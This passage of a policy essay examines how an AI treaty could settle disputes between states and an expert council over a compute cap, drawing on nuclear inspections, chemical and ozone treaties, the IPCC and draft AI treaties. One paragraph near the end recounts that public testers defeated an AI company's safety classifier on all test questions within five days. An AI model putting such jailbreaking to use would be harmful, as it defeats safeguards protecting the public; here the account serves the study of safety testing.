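The United States probably did not stay out for fear of being overruled. The Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out, and the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, so a government that disagreed with every evaluation could sign and carry on as before. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Rivalry could explain why both the United States and China stayed out, because neither would want to open its models to outside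 evaluation if the other did not.

Other governments that took part wanted different things from the process. Libnanews (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to take the question of standards to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Her position is the closest to Finke's third premise, because she seems willing to share the assessment of risk as long as each government keeps its own policy, the division of labour that the Red Book recommended. Neither leader's remarks show why their country was not among the first to sign.

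These refusals are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a council. Governments cited regulation, authoritarian partners and wording far more often than the size of the danger, and they do not always state their real reasons. To test this directly, negotiators would have to offer the same limits with and without an expert council and see which governments changed their minds. They could do this in private talks before a treaty.

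### Strong belief and nuclear inspections

Finke assumes that states care less about sovereignty when they fear a large-scale danger. If he is right, the problem would be smaller in a serious negotiation. His example is nuclear weapons. President Kennedy told the UN in 1961 that mankind must end war or war would end mankind, and he reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that states with such beliefs later accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although states had never before voluntarily given an international body this much control.

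Most of the states that accepted the inspections had not come close to nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of parties without nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exempted themselves, as did France and China when they joined in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, though their governments almost certainly considered nuclear war dangerous.

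The superpowers' own negotiations after the missile crisis are a harder test, and they count against Finke. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground explosions, and the Soviets offered two or three. They could not agree. That August, only months after the crisis, they signed a weaker treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could monitor this ban from a distance, without foreign inspectors.

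Countries without nuclear weapons also had reasons other than fear to accept inspections, since the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. To reassure them, President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. Japan still took six years to ratify the treaty after signing it in 1970. The same concern could arise over AI if a leading state asked others to accept the council's judgment but exempted itself.

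Some evidence supports Finke. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and most states have accepted it, though Brazil and Argentina have not. The general pattern is consistent with the idea that a clearer danger makes governments more willing to let outsiders in.

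Yet even the strictest inspections do not require a government to accept an expert's judgment about risk. Inspectors check whether a government has diverted nuclear material, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, whose members are states, decides whether the state has broken its obligations. Nobody at the agency decides how many reactors the world can safely have. The comparison therefore supports inspections of data centres under a compute cap better than it supports a council that decides when the cap may rise.

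Finke assumes that the parties are very afraid of AI, but he still ranks sovereignty second among his four criteria for a relaxation condition, behind accuracy and ahead of verifiability and precedent.

The signing example suggests when his assumption would hold. Suppose a state becomes more convinced of the danger, and the value it places on cooperation rises from 10 to 14. If the average loss from disagreements stays at 13, membership is worth 1 and the state signs. But a state that fears AI more also has more to lose if the council lifts the cap too early. If the average loss also rises by 40%, to 18.2, membership is worth −4.2, less than before. A leading builder that comes to share the council's fears would probably object less to its decisions, but a buyer of AI that is already more afraid than the council might become even less willing to let it decide.

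## Rules for when parties and experts disagree

A state that expects to disagree with an expert council may still sign a treaty if it can accept the rule for settling such disagreements. Treaties have used several rules, and how well each works depends on why the state and the council disagree.

### Consensus and the asbestos veto

The Rotterdam Convention covers international trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban any of them. When the parties put a chemical on the convention's list, each country announces whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must respect that decision. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts recommends chemicals for the list. It considers only whether countries in at least two regions of the world have banned or severely restricted the chemical on the basis of a risk evaluation. The more than 160 parties can then add the chemical only by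 consensus.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the test after Australia, Chile and the European Community reported their restrictions on it. The parties considered listing it in 2006 and have failed to agree ever since, most recently in 2025. Each time a handful of governments objected. Canada was the most prominent at first, and Russia and Kazakhstan, two of the largest producers, have objected in later years.

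The dispute appears to be about facts. Objectors have argued that chrysotile is less dangerous than other asbestos and that workers can handle it safely. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies all asbestos, including chrysotile, as a cause of cancer in humans.

Canada's record suggests that interests mattered more than medical evidence. Its health ministry advised in 2006 that it would prefer to list chrysotile, according to documents released later, but the federal government objected to the listing. The medical evidence had hardly changed in 2012, when the government announced that it would stop objecting after a new government in Quebec withdrew support for reopening a mine.

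A better report from the committee would therefore have achieved little. A consensus rule protects a state whose values differ from everyone else's, but it equally protects a state that wants to keep selling a product. In this case, the rule hurt importing countries, which did not get a formal warning.

The convention's text is easier to change than its list of chemicals, because three quarters of the parties voting can amend the text as a last resort. The parties used such a vote in 2019 to set up a compliance committee. Switzerland and other governments have since proposed a second list, to which the parties could add chemicals by a vote when they cannot reach consensus, but the 2025 conference did not adopt the proposal.

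### The ozone treaty's double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows a large majority of parties to overrule the rest. To tighten the controls on a substance the treaty already lists, the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, as long as it has the support of majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new control then binds every party, and no parliament has to ratify it.

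About three quarters of the 198 parties count as developing countries, so without the second condition they could reach the required 132 votes alone. With it, if every party votes, about 25 developed countries or about 75 developing ones can block a change. The original rule instead required the two thirds to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured the heaviest users. A similar rule for AI, with votes weighted by computing power, would let the United States block any change.

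Under the Montreal Protocol, three expert panels assess the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of substitutes. They report at least every four years but do not set limits themselves. The original 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990, as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes became available, the parties agreed to end this use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

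The parties have so far adopted all such changes by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped them agree, because a government that knows the others can outvote it has a reason to negotiate. But nobody knows whether a major power would obey a control it had voted against. The rule also does not cover new groups of chemicals. To control those, the parties must amend the treaty, which protects sovereignty because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

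Disputes over exemptions have continued. Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A technical committee advises whether growers have a feasible alternative, and the parties decide how much they may use. In 2004 the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting, largely because the United States wanted far larger exemptions than European governments thought justified. Whether an alternative is economically feasible depends partly on how much cost farmers should bear, so the committee's question was not purely technical.

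### Whose caution decides

The asbestos and ozone votes concern whether to impose a control. Under a compute cap, the control already exists and the parties must decide whether to lift it, so a veto favours the most cautious party. Similarly, the whaling moratorium has lasted partly because a catch limit above zero needs three quarters of the votes.

Suppose five parties accept the experts' estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and each wants to keep the cap when that probability is above its threshold. They differ only in their thresholds, which are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 25%.

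| Rule | Cap lifts when the probability falls below | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| All must agree to lift it | 0.5% | The most cautious party |
| Four of five must agree to lift it | 1% | The second most cautious |
| A simple majority decides | 2% | The party in the middle |
| All must agree to keep it | 25% | The least cautious party |

Switching from the first rule to the last changes the outcome by a factor of 50, even with the same parties, experts and evidence. If the two least cautious parties are the ones building AI, they need only one other vote under a simple majority. A double majority, which also requires most non-builders to agree, lowers the figure from 2% to 1%.

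A treaty could make the cap easier to tighten than to loosen, for instance by requiring a simple majority to tighten it and four fifths to loosen it. That would suit states that fear a catastrophe more than delay. The least cautious party, whose signature may matter most, would ask for the reverse.

None of these rules helps when the parties dispute the estimate itself. A vote then settles what the treaty does, but the losing parties still think they are right about the facts.

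### Approving the experts' words

Governments can deal with disputes about facts by agreeing on a text with the experts before anyone acts on it, because a minister can hardly dismiss a sentence that his own delegation accepted. At the IPCC, scientists write the reports and government delegates approve the summaries line by line, while the scientists make sure that the wording stays true to the full report. After approval, all governments recognise the findings as a factual basis, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026).

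Governments can also use their power to approve a summary to remove inconvenient findings. In 2014 they cut figures that grouped countries by income from the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, so the delegates had not shown them to be wrong. The figures were relevant to which countries should pay for cutting emissions, a question on which governments have competing interests.

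Governments can approve a report's findings and still disagree about what status to give them. In October 2018 the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of its report on global warming of 1.5 °C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, and the US State Department said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. The talks required consensus, so the disputed text was dropped. In its final decision, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion".

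In January 2026 President Trump announced the United States' withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other bodies and agreements, which the White House accused of promoting "globalist agendas over U.S. priorities" or of being ineffective, as Pulver reports in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*. In 2025 the administration had already told federal employees not to work on the panel's next report. Pielke (2026) writes in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* that, for UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. He argues that the move harms American interests because the United States helped create the panel in the 1980s partly as a check on exaggerated scientific claims.

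The United States left even though it had a say over every line of the summaries, which counts against the idea that governments will accept an expert body if they can control its wording. The White House objected to what it thought such bodies were for, so editing the summaries would not have resolved its objection.

The remaining governments failed for the sixth time running to agree when the next reports should appear at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Dozens of European, African and Pacific countries want the reports in 2028, in time for a review of climate policies at that year's UN conference. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* reports that a group led by Saudi Arabia, India and Russia prefers 2029 and says some developing countries need more time to study the science.

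The case for a slower pace may be sincere. The panel chose the authors only in August 2025, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes a schedule of less than three years as unprecedented. But the last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest of the four proposed options and in July 2029 under the slowest, so governments have held up the panel's work plan over a difference of ten months.

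The dispute spread to the budget. According to a French diplomatic source quoted by La Nación, opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when China joined the majority. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the panel agreed its 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable again. Talks on the dates resume in Singapore in March 2027.

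States cannot edit the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but they could delay a council's verdicts or withhold its funding. While a cap is in place, a late verdict has the same effect as a refusal to lift it. Line-by-line approval would also be slow. The IPCC publishes its main reports every five to seven years, and a finding about AI would be out of date long before the next report.

### Two governments with a veto

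The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI lets experts act quickly but gives two governments final authority. The treaty itself initially prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for runs above 10²². A technical body can propose changes to these thresholds. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, oversees the technical body and can appoint and dismiss its head. Both governments must agree to any Council decision, and either can veto a decision of the technical body.

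In an emergency, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not make clear whether one government could use its general veto to cancel the change sooner.

Both governments must agree to raise the limit or to lower it for longer than 30 days, so the more cautious one can block an increase and the less cautious one can block a longer reduction. Blocking a reduction could be more dangerous, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for five years, a training run at an unchanged limit would achieve what took 243 times as much computation at the start. The draft restricts research on better training methods to prevent this, but secret research is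 harder to detect than a data centre.

Other parties have no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, and they may suggest amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. Any training run between the two thresholds, wherever it takes place, needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A French laboratory with an unusual medical model might therefore need China's consent to train it in Lyon, unless the technical body had granted an exemption.

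Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that a treaty with few decision-makers can adapt faster. They leave room for more members on the Council. The design removes most of Finke's problem for the two leading powers, since experts can't overrule either of them for long. The other parties would bear most of the loss of sovereignty, and would defer to two rival governments instead of to scientists. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join anyway, because of the danger from AI, the benefits of membership and pressure from the two leading powers.

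### Safety institutes that can stop a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would give experts much more power. It would rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test AI models. The institutes would set a computing power threshold and revise it as needed. Developers above the threshold would have to convince the institutes during training that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If the institutes found such a risk, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

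This is close to the Red Book's division of labour, because scientists test the model and governments enforce the result. But deciding what is "unacceptable" involves a judgment about how cautious to be, which the Red Book would have left to governments. A state that accepts a 3% risk would have to stop a model that exceeded an institute's 1% limit. The parties could avoid this by writing the limit into the treaty and asking the institutes only whether a model exceeds it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a partial version of this, in which developers might have to prove that risks stay below quantified levels.

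Scholefield and colleagues' proposal avoids disputes over how much weight to give unemployment by excluding labour-market risks from its scope. An institute could therefore stop a model only for misuse or for malfunction, which includes loss of control. In the worked example, State A cared mostly about jobs. It could not use the treaty to hold back a model that threatened them, but it could still restrict the model at home.

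The weak point is conflict of interest, because the institutes belong to governments. Security rules may allow each institute to examine in depth only the models developed in its own country, in which case the others would have to accept its results. An American institute that cleared an American model would face the same suspicion as the Soviet experts who explained Chernobyl. The recommendations also contain no rule for cases where two institutes reach opposite conclusions. Requiring both the home institute and a foreign one to clear each model would help, but companies and intelligence agencies would resist giving foreigners that much access.

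### Five years first, conditions later

Finke recommends a cap that would take effect immediately and last five years, but postpones the hardest decision, which is under what conditions the cap could be relaxed. A new organisation would work out those conditions during the five years, and the parties would accept or reject them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

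Finke takes the idea of two stages from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, so he puts the limits first and postpones only the conditions for easing them. The parties could also see how the cap affected safety research before setting those conditions.

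He wants the parties, rather than the organisation, to decide whether to accept the conditions, because some parties will fear AI more than others. He thinks their consent guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict.

Finke does not discuss what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension, but the agreement "should end after 5 years", so presumably the cap lapses. This is the last rule in the table of five parties, under which everyone must agree to keep the cap, so the least cautious party decides. A leading builder of AI could reject every proposal and wait for the cap to lapse, but it would more probably use the approaching deadline to bargain for weak conditions. Finke also notes that under any fixed time limit, developers who expect the cap to end can prepare to expand as soon as it does, and everyone with an interest in the decision knows when to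 lobby.

The parties could reverse the default, so that the cap continues until they agree on conditions. The most cautious party would then have the veto, and the builder might never sign. Finke suggests a compromise in which agreement among a chosen group of parties would be enough to move to the next phase. The negotiators would still have to choose the group, and each state would want to be in it.

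Using his own judgment, he rates each kind of condition on how well it preserves sovereignty and how accurately it tracks the danger.

| What ends or relaxes the cap | Sovereignty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | High | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Low | Medium |
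| Progress in preparedness | Medium | High |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | High | Not applicable |

No condition scores "high" in both columns. The two that score best on sovereignty let a state refuse later, which is also why they give little assurance about the danger. Finke does not rate his recommended design, which combines several rows. It probably deserves "high" for sovereignty during the first five years, but after that its rating depends on which conditions the parties accept. If those conditions let an expert body judge progress in preparedness, the parties will again face a council whose verdict they may dislike, although they will at least have chosen its instructions.

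### Leaving with notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the largest training run the cap allows and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time that state was ready. If no such state existed, he would leave the clause out, partly because states have disputed past withdrawals, such as North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

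Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied withdrawal clauses in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke reports that four months falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods they analysed, so most require longer notice. Four months isn't unusual for a security treaty, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months, while the Paris Agreement requires a year.

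A state that simply disagrees with the experts could also use the clause. The usual wording in arms control treaties lets each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". A government whose economy was stagnating could claim that the council's refusal to raise the cap had done so. The other parties might not believe the claim, but in Finke's scenario they could do little more than complain.

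The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same wording but makes withdrawal much less attractive. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence, using force as a last resort. A state that wants to leave to train larger models would gain nothing, so the right to withdraw is of little use in a dispute about how dangerous those models are.

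The parties might want something in between, like the exit fee in the earlier example, which satisfied both the hesitant state and the state that feared the other would leave.

### Asking experts narrower questions

The rules described so far deal with disagreement after the experts have given their verdict. Finke's variant changes the question the experts are asked. A council judges solutions to a list of technical problems, without having to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe.

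Besides mathematical proofs of safety, he describes two candidates. One requires an AI model whose outputs researchers can fully explain with a complete set of understandable "features", the concepts the model uses in its internal calculations. The other requires a capable model that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output.

Writing specific questions into the agreement removes some disputes. A council that decides whether testers broke through a model's defences does not need to weigh unemployment against extinction or decide how much risk is tolerable. A government could read the questions before signing, so it would know much better what it was consenting to. Experts' answers should also vary less than estimates of the probability of extinction, which differed by a factor of more than 100 between the two groups that debated AI risk in 2023.

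But the parties still assign weights to the risks when they choose the questions. If a treaty lists five problems about controlling AI and none about employment, job loss gets a weight of zero, just as it would if a council ignored the subject. State A would object during the negotiations instead of ten years later. This makes the treaty more stable, since a state that loses the argument can still refuse to join, but it does not make agreement easier.

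A party's caution also affects how it wants tests designed. The company Anthropic hired people to attack a system that screens an AI model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions, although many succeeded on some. Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public, and within five days several people had defeated the system on every question, as Finke recounts. A council asked whether anyone could do this would have answered "no" after the first trial and "yes" after the second. Somebody has to decide how long a test must last and how many failures are too many, and a cautious party will ask for longer tests.

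A list of problems can also be incomplete. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 2%, and solving every problem on the list would remove 1.2 percentage points of it. The remaining 0.8% risk would be acceptable to the council in the worked example but not to a buyer of AI with a threshold of 0.5%. Knowing that 0.8% remains requires the overall estimate that the list was meant to replace. Finke acknowledges this gap and warns that none of his conditions would be enough on its own.

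The asbestos case shows another limit of narrow questions. They help least when a party profits from the disagreement, and most when parties sincerely differ over weights or caution. The Rotterdam committee already answers a narrow question, and hardly anyone could deny that several regions had restricted chrysotile. The objectors vetoed the listing anyway because they had an interest in blocking it.

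Finke's final recommendation points to a compromise between narrow questions and a single overall estimate. The conditions the parties accept must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, which could include mass unemployment. Experts could then report on each danger separately, and each danger would have its own limit.

In the worked example, the parties might agree to lift the cap once the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.5% and the probability of mass job loss is at most 30%. At those limits, the council's total is 6.5 and State A's is 19. Both are below the benefit of 20, so the two would agree to lift the cap despite their very different weights, without having to decide how many jobs equal a catastrophe.

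The drawback is that the cap sometimes lasts too long. With a 0.6% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of mass job loss, the council's total would be 6.5 and State A's 7.2. Both would want to lift the cap, but the first limit would forbid it. If safety research succeeded while the threat to jobs stayed at 40%, the council would have to keep a cap it no longer thought necessary, because State A had insisted on the second limit when it signed.
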